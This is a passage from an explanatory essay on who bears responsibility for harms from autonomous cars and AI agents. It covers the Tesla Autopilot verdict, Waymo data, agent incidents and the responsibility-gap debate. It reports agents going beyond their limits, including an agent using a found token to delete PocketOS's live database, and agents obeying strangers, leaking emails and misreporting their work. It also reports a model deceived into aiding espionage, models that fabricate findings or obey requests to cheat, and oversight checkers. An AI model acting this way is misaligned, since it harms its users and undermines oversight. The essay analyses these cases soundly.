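The size of the punitive award is also in dispute. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. Bloom applied that limit to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. Tesla and its supporters argue that it should apply only to Tesla's own share of the compensation, and that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages to an amount equal to that share.

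| Possible result if the finding of liability stands | Punitive damages | Total against Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| The jury's award | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's share of the compensation | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| An amount equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.6 million |

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit to reverse the judgment or reduce the award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the case as pending.

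Tesla's honesty in the lawsuit is a separate issue from whether it had been reckless in designing the car years earlier, just as what Boeing said is separate from what its product did. Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain data from the crash did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. Tesla noted in its motion that the judge had rejected an accusation of bad faith before the trial. In October 2025, however, she sanctioned the company for what Electrek quotes as "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

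The outcome also depended on who the victims were. Marquette University Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver, and in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered no damages. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so McGee's fault reduced what Tesla owed them but did not cancel it.

Few juries get to consider these questions, because Tesla usually settles. In September 2026 it settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine, killing the car's driver and seriously injuring his brother. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the terms are confidential. Drivers also still override the system with the accelerator. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Tesla that crashed into a house in Texas and killed a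 76-year-old woman after its driver pressed the pedal all the way down.

### When nobody in the car has to drive

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle in advance who is responsible for the driving. A car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching the road. It must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. Each qualifying car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually its manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the car drives.

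Some of these cars will still need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the *user-in-charge*. While the car is driving itself, this person is immune from prosecution for offences arising from how it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and whether passengers wear seat belts. If the car signals them to take over, it must give them enough time to prepare, and their immunity continues during that time. The car must also be able to cope if they don't respond. A signal that came less than a second before a crash would not meet these conditions. If a car needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

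The Act also deals with the kinds of deception alleged in the Boeing and Tesla cases. A company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds safety information, and senior managers can be personally liable. Another offence covers marketing that could mislead people into thinking an unauthorised car can drive itself.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of the scheme needs further regulations before it applies. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 and allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. On that timetable, the Act's central change, shifting responsibility from the user to the company, has not yet taken effect.

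In the United States, driverless taxis arrived before the law had fully adapted. When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had nobody to ticket. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers issue a notice to the company instead.

The cause of an injury can still be complicated when a car has no driver. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The human driver, who fled, caused the first injury, and the software caused the dragging. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to NHTSA, and in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

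Waymo has published the most extensive safety data on driverless cars. By September 2025, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculated that they had about 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury, and about 80% fewer involving any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. In a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, estimated an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because there were few serious crashes.

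Deaths are rarer still. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the human one:

**miles needed ≈ 3 ÷ human death rate per mile**

Driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A single death would increase the required distance. Waymo's 127 million miles were strong evidence about injuries but too few to show this about deaths.

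These comparisons have other limits. Waymo's cars drove mainly on city streets in places with mild weather, so the results may not hold for snow or rural roads. The figures for human drivers come largely from police reports, which miss many minor crashes, so researchers have to adjust for the undercount. Other companies' records are harder to assess because NHTSA requires them to report crashes but not the miles they drive, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

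Crash counts also don't show who was at fault. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. This counts as a fatal crash involving a Waymo. Insurance claims give a better indication of responsibility. Researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined liability claims over 25.3 million of Waymo's driverless miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

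An average can also hide an error that the whole fleet shares. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo's cars were illegally passing stopped school buses, and by early December it had counted about 20 cases. A human driver with this habit would endanger children on one route, but an error in Waymo's software can endanger them wherever its cars drive, because they all run much the same software. Waymo updated the software in November, but the district reported more violations afterwards, and the company announced a formal recall in December.

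## AI agents in accidents and in misuse

A driverless car can only drive, so its makers know roughly which mistakes to test for. An AI agent with access to a company's computers can delete files, send emails or spend money, depending on what it judges a task to require. If it judges badly, it may cause an accident that nobody had thought to guard against. The same independence saves a criminal user work, and may also let him avoid looking closely at what he is doing.

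### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In nine seconds, it deleted the live data PocketOS's customers relied on, along with the recent backups. Jer Crane, who founded PocketOS, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

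According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume (roughly a disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found the token it needed, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to the job and sent Railway a single command. The volume turned out to hold the live data.

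On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. PocketOS eventually got its data back, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

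When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It said it had not checked, and that it should have asked him first or found a non-destructive solution. Crane calls this a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised readers to be skeptical of details that came from the chatbot. This caution is justified because a language model asked to explain a disaster will write something plausible, whether or not it matches what led to the command. The agents that broke into Hugging Face left better evidence because they wrote down their reasoning as they worked. If the PocketOS agent's explanation is accurate, it intended to delete a volume but not to destroy the customers' data.

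The agent also quoted one of its standing instructions, never to run destructive "git" commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the instruction, read literally, did not cover deleting a volume at Railway. The agent wrote afterwards that deleting a volume was far worse than anything the instruction mentioned. It could evidently apply the rule's purpose when asked about it, but had not done so while working on the login problem. Crane concludes that written instructions are only advice to a model, and that the systems it connects to have to enforce the limits.

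Several arrangements that people had made beforehand turned the agent's choice into a disaster.

| Arrangement | Who was responsible for it | What a different arrangement would have done |
|---|---|---|
| A token lay in a file that the agent could read | PocketOS | The agent would have had no token to use |
| A token for managing web addresses could also delete volumes | Railway | Railway would have refused the command |
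| Railway deleted volumes without asking for confirmation | Railway | A person could have stopped the deletion, provided the agent could not confirm it by itself |
| The backups were on the same volume as the data | Railway designed it and PocketOS relied on it | PocketOS could have restored its data quickly |

Any one of these changes would probably have prevented the loss or kept it small, even if the agent had made the same choice. Crane mainly blames Railway and Cursor, but he is not a neutral witness, since he had already contacted lawyers and did not yet know that the data would be recovered. He says that Railway gave no warning of how much the token could do, but also that its users had been asking for more limited tokens for years. Railway had documented the problem with the backups, writing that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Reading the documentation would have taken minutes,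 so by Perrier's measure PocketOS should probably have known.

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly attributes the loss to a decision to give the agent access to the production system. If Crane is right, nobody at PocketOS knowingly made that decision. The company let the agent read a file containing a key but did not know what the key gave access to.

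A human programmer with the same token could have made the same mistake, and the weaknesses at Railway did not depend on AI. But few programmers would respond to a login problem in a test system by searching unrelated files for a password and deleting a disk, so people had been able to tolerate those weaknesses.

### Agents that asked the wrong person

The PocketOS agent would have done no harm if it had stopped to ask Crane. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail when agents stop and whom they ask. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to email, chat, files and a scheduler. Four of them used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case. Each ran on its own virtual machine, where it could run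 commands and rewrite its own instructions. Each had an owner who had set it up and had authority over it, but other people could also send it messages.

One researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails. After some searching, it suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. It asked her whether to go ahead, she said yes, and it asked again. Then it wiped its email software, which its owner had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website.

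Ash double-checked before taking a drastic action, as most safety advice recommends, but it asked the person who wanted the deletion and had nothing to lose by it. It did not consult its owner, whose system it was about to break.

Other agents also complied with requests from whoever was talking to them. One gave a non-owner who claimed to be in a hurry a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. An agent called Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number from one of its owner's emails, but when someone asked for the whole email, it sent it with the number included. After a non-owner told two agents to reply to each other's messages, they did so for at least nine days. When asked to monitor a file, Ash started two background programs with no stopping point and reported that the setup was complete.

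The agents also refused some requests. One would not forge the sender's address on an email, however harmless the researcher made it sound, and another would not alter stored emails. Two agents rejected a stranger who claimed that he was their owner and that an impostor had taken over his accounts. But they checked his story poorly, by asking whoever was using the account he said the impostor controlled.

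Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, and their study does not estimate how often they do. They explain the failures using Reuth Mirsky's 0-to-5 scale, which is separate from the scales described earlier. A level 2 agent can carry out well-defined parts of a task by itself. A level 3 agent can also recognise when a situation is beyond it and hand control to a person. The OpenClaw agents took actions suited to level 4, such as installing software and changing their own settings, but their understanding only reached level 2.

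Yet the agents often asked for help, and they usually came back for detailed instructions even when their owners told them to work independently. The problem was that they asked at the wrong times. An agent has to stop when it cannot continue, but it may not notice any reason to stop when it has found a harmful way to continue. Fixed checkpoints like those Safin and Balta describe would help, provided that the right person is present at each one.

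The agents were also bad at judging whose instructions to follow. A language model receives its owner's orders, a stranger's email and the contents of a web page all as text, and Shapira and colleagues think this makes it impossible to authenticate instructions reliably. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a test in which outside evaluators hid malicious instructions in material that agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newer models when a second AI system checked their actions. But the evaluators had developed the attacks against an older model, and attackers who could practise on the newer ones might do better. The test also does not show how those models would treat a stranger who openly asks for something that sounds reasonable, as Ash's visitors did.

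### How closely people check

If an agent cannot tell when to stop, a person has to stop it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests they get from agents, then surveyed a larger group. About 48% of those who answered said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of having an agent.

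People probably overestimate how careful they are. Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with an agent. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission request with a plainly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. An automatic checker, the second AI system mentioned above, blocked 89% of the same commands.

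Anthropic published these figures to justify turning the checker on by default, so it had a reason to make human reviewers look bad. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where their own projects were not at risk. But even if real users caught three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

The figures also show that an inattentive reviewer adds little to another safeguard. The checker let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is reasonable if such requests are rare and stand out, because the testers' attention declined as they reviewed more requests.

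Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use. This is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the requests are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. Plans arrive less often than permission requests and concern how to do the job, which users have opinions about. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that advising an agent gives people more influence than approving its individual actions.

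*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers' supervision begins when they configure an agent and continues through planning and checking. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers found agents' code hard to review and sometimes relied on whether it passed its tests. Tests can show that the finished code works, but they don't detect a command that the agent runs along the way, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's data.

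People outside the software industry face similar choices as agents take over everyday errands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven and spent an average of eight seconds on each decision.

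Another group first set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never". Even with these rules in place, the group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. In 114 of 140 cases they chose "ask", which postponed the decision, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. People had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

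Some of these approvals may have been sensible. In the group that approved every action, 30 of 34 people allowed the assistant to phone the airport and confirm their flight, which they had not requested but may have found useful. Yan recruited part of the second group separately, so the comparison between the groups is not fully randomized. But the approvals would matter in a dispute, because the log would record that the user had agreed to the action, however briefly they had looked at it.

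### Less labour and less skill

Criminals use the same agents, sometimes supervising them more carefully. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude Code to try to break into the systems of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself.

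People chose the targets and made the critical decisions, such as whether to go from examining a system to attacking it, and which stolen data to keep. In one part of the operation, the model worked for one to four hours while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the spies were approvers. They had also deceived the model, which Anthropic trains to refuse such work, by claiming to be security professionals testing a client's defences. They split the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

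The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, based partly on how fast the requests arrived, and it refers to the share of the work, not of the responsibility. Only the spies intended harm, so the case is clearly misuse. They would have been just as guilty if they had hired a team of hackers under the same false pretences. But they would have needed to find, pay and deceive that team, and any member might have become suspicious and told somebody.

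The spies had some of the same problems with AI agents as honest users. Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work. The group had to check Claude's results, much as Ash's owner had to check whether the secret was really gone. Making agents more truthful about their work would help both spies and honest users.

A state-sponsored group already has money and skilled staff, so its use of agents does not show that unskilled people can do the same. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides some evidence that they can. By August 2026, the company had found every kind of attacker it investigated using agents in the same way. One politically motivated hacker and several people seeking money had each kept up attacks on many victims, which would have required several skilled operators a year earlier. Investigators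 used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a government or a large gang, and Anthropic says they can no longer do so.

Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account on how concerning its use of AI was. The share with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation.

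Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The scores also do not measure damage. Most of the attackers used AI mainly to prepare, for instance to write malicious software, and used it much less once they were inside a victim's network. The evidence that AI reduces the labour and skill an attack requires is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has already caused any particular amount of extra harm.

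### Cheating by delegation

Autonomy may also make people more willing to do wrong. A person who delegates a task can benefit from a dishonest act without performing or even describing it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested this with a die-roll game. Participants saw the results of ten rolls in private and reported them, earning one cent for each point they reported. An honest player would earn about 35 cents on average, and one who always claimed a six would earn 60.

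In the first study, 597 people played in one of four ways. Some reported the rolls themselves. The rest had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

| How the person took part | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data from which the machine would learn | About 50% |
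| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study let people choose whether to delegate, and those who delegated behaved in much the same way. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the *moral cost* of cheating, the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the roll is one, report six" has spelled out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to decide what to report.

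This explanation fits the drop from 95% to 75% less well, because writing a false rule is as explicit as telling the lie oneself. The researchers had not expected this drop. Some people may also find it easier to be dishonest when the machine makes the false report. A dial setting is not itself a false statement, which complicates the comparison. The 15% figure counts people as dishonest based on the goal they gave the machine, which is fair only if they understood what the machine would do with it.

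In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language to either a human or a language model. In the dice game, they asked humans and models for about the same amount of cheating. In a game about declaring income for tax, they asked for slightly more from machines, wanting human agents to declare 85% of their income on average and machines 83%. Delegating to a machine therefore corrupts people little more than delegating to a person does, as long as they have to write out the request. Controls that let people ask for a result without mentioning the method have a larger effect.

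Humans and machines differed more in how they responded to dishonest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents obeyed in only roughly 25–40% of cases, even though refusing cost them money. The language models obeyed in about 95% of cases in the dice game and about 60% in the tax game. A person who wants a subordinate to cheat risks a refusal, and these results suggest that the risk is lower when the subordinate is a machine.

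The experiments used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind those of late 2026, so the percentages may no longer hold. Köbis and colleagues found that warnings made the models less obedient. A flat prohibition on misreporting the die helped more than general reminders about fairness, and it worked best at the end of the user's own instructions. But somebody has to write such a prohibition separately for each task, and a user who hopes the model will cheat is unlikely to add it.

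### The user who avoids asking

Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad" and a smiley face. The instruction is hard to read as a request for honesty, although the participant did not ask the machine to cheat.

Suppose a restaurant has 200 online reviews averaging 3.8 stars and gets about ten new ones a week. The owner tells an agent to raise the average to 4.5 by next Friday and does not ask how. The agent posts hundreds of fake reviews, and the café next door loses customers. The owner never mentioned fake reviews and did not want to hear about them. His fault could fall into any of the four grades in the Model Penal Code.

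The restaurant owner acted *purposely* only if he aimed at the fake reviews, as a goal or as a means. Purpose is easy to show in the dice game, because the only way to earn more than the dice allow is to misreport them. Anyone who understood the game and turned the dial fully to profit needed the machine to misreport the rolls. The restaurant owner's plan would have worked equally well with genuine praise, so it is less clear that he intended the fraud.

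Whether he acted *knowingly* depends on what he realised about his goal. Raising the average of 200 reviews from 3.8 to 4.5 takes 280 new five-star reviews. If he had done this sum, he would have been practically certain that no honest method could produce them in a week. The harder a goal is to reach honestly, the closer the person who sets it comes to knowing that the agent will use dishonest methods.

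He may have avoided doing the sum because he suspected the answer, which resembles wilful blindness. But that term fits less well at the time he gave the order, because the agent had not yet chosen its method and there was no fact for him to be blind to. It fits better a few days later, when dozens of glowing reviews from people who never ate there appear every night and he still asks nothing.

*Recklessness* fits the ordinary version of the case best. The owner recognises a real chance that the agent will cheat, hopes that it won't, and goes ahead without checking. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure shows why this is hard to excuse. Suppose the chance of fake reviews is 60% with his instruction and 10% if he adds a sentence forbidding them. The difference, δ, is 0.50, and because adding the sentence takes almost no effort, his blame is also about 0.50. He could object that an honest agent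 would raise the rating less, but losing fraudulent gains should not reduce his blame under the measure.

A user who never considered that the agent might cheat was at most *negligent*. This defence is more believable from a first-time user than from someone whose agent has already cut corners. It is also harder to believe the less realistic the goal was.

Agents are meant to choose their own methods, so letting them do so is not in itself a fault. Crane did not specify every step for his coding agent either, but he had forbidden some destructive commands and stood to gain nothing from the deletion. The restaurant owner, by contrast, profits from the method he avoids learning about.

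It is usually difficult to prove what such a person was thinking, because a hint to an employee over lunch leaves no trace. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence. Instructions to an agent are normally written, and their wording can show what the person had in mind. The participant who wrote that he would not be "too sad" to earn more would find it hard to claim that cheating had never occurred to him.

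## The responsibility gap

The restaurant owner who avoided asking how his agent raised his rating was probably at fault, and the dispute was over how serious his fault was. Fault is harder to assign when an AI system injures someone even though its makers tested it carefully and its owner followed the instructions. A *responsibility gap* arises when it seems that someone should be held responsible for a harm, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist and whether they matter.

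### The argument

Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap*. One of his examples is based on AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. He imagines a later model that learns to walk more efficiently and starts galloping because it saves battery power. It gallops through a flat and injures a small child. Sony never programmed it to gallop, and the child's parents only switched it on.

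Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not mistaken what they are doing. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. The two papers share an argument:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had control over whether it happened.
2. Nobody can adequately foresee or control what some learning machines do.
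3. These machines cannot be responsible themselves.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

Matthias begins with instruction manuals to show how people lose control. A manual transfers control of a machine from the manufacturer to the owner by specifying what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If a man burns down his house with an ordinary candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. But no manual can specify the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning in use.

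Programmers also can't check such a machine by reading its code, because a neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can interpret directly. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make mistakes. Matthias describes sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey tower that hosts a week-long conference on the 34th floor. The control system must learn to keep idle lifts there, then unlearn this when the conference ends, and some passengers will have a long wait while it adjusts. Human supervision often can't help, because people use these machines for work that is too fast for humans or in places without experts, such as a rural clinic with no pathologist.

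Sparrow provides most of the case that machines cannot be responsible. He argues that holding someone responsible makes sense only if we could punish or reward them, and that punishment requires suffering. A court could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that moved us, so that we would owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a moral person at risk. A machine could therefore intend an outcome, in the behavioural sense discussed earlier, without being responsible for it. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be held responsible for them. Since he believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, he concludes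 that using such machines as weapons would be wrong. He did not apply this conclusion to the weapons of 2007, which he considered similar to artillery that may miss.

Some harms are nobody's fault but don't create a responsibility gap. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a Mars rover with a 20-minute signal delay and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. He treats this as an ordinary accident whose cost society bears. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, says there is a gap only if the machine's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, says there is a gap only if a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. If Sony and the parents took proper care, the robot dog case seems to meet both conditions, since a person who ran through a flat and knocked over a child would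 usually be to blame.

### Why deliberate misuse seems to escape

The responsibility gap argument is about harm that nobody intended. The spies who used Claude Code could not have predicted every command it ran, but they are no less responsible for the harm, because they intended to break in and chose the targets.

Carelessness also prevents a gap. Königs imagines an engineer who deploys a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify its risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She could not have predicted what it would do, but she is to blame for not trying to make it safer. A gap can therefore arise only if no one involved acted maliciously, recklessly or negligently.

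Responsibility for misuse is less clear when the machine does something the criminal didn't want. Suppose a thief tells an agent to steal card numbers from a hotel chain, and the agent also shuts down a hospital that shares the hotel's network, which the thief did not intend and may not have foreseen. He was probably still reckless, because he knew the agent might damage other people's systems and theft cannot justify even a small risk of that. He is responsible even if the police never identify him.

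### Control over a risk

Himmelreich disputes the claim that commanders have no control over what autonomous weapons do. By his definition, a person controls an outcome if there is an order they can give such that

- if they gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander sends a drone on patrol, and on 2% of such patrols it would bomb surrendering soldiers. She does not control whether it bombs these particular soldiers, since the same order usually leads to no such bombing. But she controls whether there is a 2% risk of it, because the risk exists if and only if she launches the drone. Himmelreich argues that this control is enough to partly ground her responsibility. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's terms, her δ is 0.02, because launching the drone raises the probability of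 such a bombing by that amount.

Matthias had considered statistical knowledge of this kind and dismissed it. He wrote that someone may know that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but this does not guarantee that a lift will not make a mistake, so it does not settle who is responsible. Much of the debate depends on whether he is right. The commander has no control over the particular harm and so is not responsible if responsibility requires such control, but if control over the risk is enough, much of the gap closes. Ordinary practice supports Himmelreich's view. A driver who speeds past a school can't predict whether a child will run into the road, but people don't excuse him on that ground.

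Armies already hold officers responsible for agents they do not directly control. Himmelreich quotes US Army doctrine that commanders are responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do", although human soldiers are also unpredictable. He cites a similar proposal by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who sees people and robots as collaborators in which the human supervises the machine and has authority over it. A defender of the gap could reply that a soldier who commits a war crime can stand trial himself, so his commander need not take all the blame. That difference is real, but Sparrow also claims more broadly that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does, which is false of humans. A gang leader who orders a murder is responsible for it along with the killer, even though the killer freely chose to obey.

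Himmelreich's argument does not close the gap completely, because someone can control a risk without being at fault. A surgeon controls whether her patient faces the risks of an operation, but she deserves no blame if a justified operation goes wrong. Himmelreich also sets aside the question of what the person knew. The parents could have left the robot dog switched off, but they had no reason to if they could not have expected it to gallop.

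### Whether the gap is rare or harmless

Königs challenges believers in the gap to describe conduct that is blameless when an autonomous machine causes harm but would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine did. The robot dog case does not meet this challenge, because a company that carefully tested an ordinary toy and missed a defect nobody could have found would also be blameless.

A defender might answer that autonomy makes blameless harm more common. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year, 90 of them through carelessness. Driverless cars replace those drivers and injure 20 people a year, 4 of them because of careless engineering. Injuries that are nobody's fault rise from 10 to 16, and from 10% of the total to 80%, so the gap widens even though 80 fewer people are hurt each year.

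Some fear that developers will stop taking care if nobody can justly blame them, punish them or make them pay compensation. Königs replies that a developer who stops taking care is careless and can be blamed for that, so there is no gap. This is right in principle, but the threat of blame deters people only if others can tell who was careless. When a system is so complex that investigators cannot say whether better testing would have prevented a harm, they may be unable to tell a careless developer from an unlucky one.

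Königs also rejects the argument about war. An army can spare civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and use the least harmful means available, whether or not anyone is responsible for each death. Sparrow says that killing enemies when nobody is responsible for their deaths treats them like vermin. Königs answers that saving one life matters more than a gesture of respect, and that an army can show respect in other ways, such as a monument. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, insists that humans must keep the moral burden of deciding to use force, but adds that a commander may also do wrong by refusing to use AI that could have reduced civilian harm.

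In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Champagne objects that nobody can consistently accept that there is a responsibility gap and not mind, just as there couldn't be a calamity that bothered no one. Königs had already considered a definition on which every gap is a problem. He says that if we adopt it, his claim becomes that there are no gaps. This part of the dispute is about how to define “responsibility gap”, and the driving example has 16 blameless injuries on either definition.

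In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. A doctor who must decide which of two patients gets the last ventilator may feel guilty for years, even if she chooses well. Letting a machine decide could spare her this guilt, but only if people accept that nobody is to blame. The relief may be incomplete, because somebody still has to decide how the machine will choose.

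### Answering for harm without being to blame

Other critics say that the gap appears only if we reduce responsibility to blame. Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no such gap, because moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. For example, people can demand an explanation or a change in behaviour even when nobody deserves punishment.

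Kiener develops this idea in detail in *AI and Responsibility*, starting with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an acknowledgement of his part in it. According to Kiener, a person is *strictly answerable* for a harm if they caused or helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

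With AI, many people meet these conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. On Kiener's view, both Carol and Dan must answer for it, as must any testers and regulators who contributed, so the difficulty is an "abundance" of responsible people.

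Matthias could accept all of this and still say that nobody is to blame for the crash. People who are strictly answerable also owe much less than people who are to blame. Dan may only have to explain why he bought the tyres and say that he is sorry. Victims may value that, but if a dozen people owe them an explanation, each may wait for somebody else to give it.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which one person of high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about punishing officers unfairly, because the person has volunteered. A general who had signed such a promise would also have a strong reason to keep unreliable weapons out of service. But volunteering may not make someone deserve blame. A mother who promises to pay for any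 window her son breaks owes the neighbours money even though she did not break the window herself.

### The desire to punish someone

Königs reports that in 2016 Danaher described a *retribution gap*, which arises when people want retribution for a harm but nobody deserves it. People who have lost a relative may want someone to suffer for it, even if everyone involved was careful. Danaher fears that if the law cannot satisfy them, they will lose trust in it or look for a scapegoat. His gap covers more cases than most such gaps because he thinks that mere negligence does not deserve retribution. Königs replies that courts can still punish careless people to deter others, and that society should not cater to a desire for retribution.

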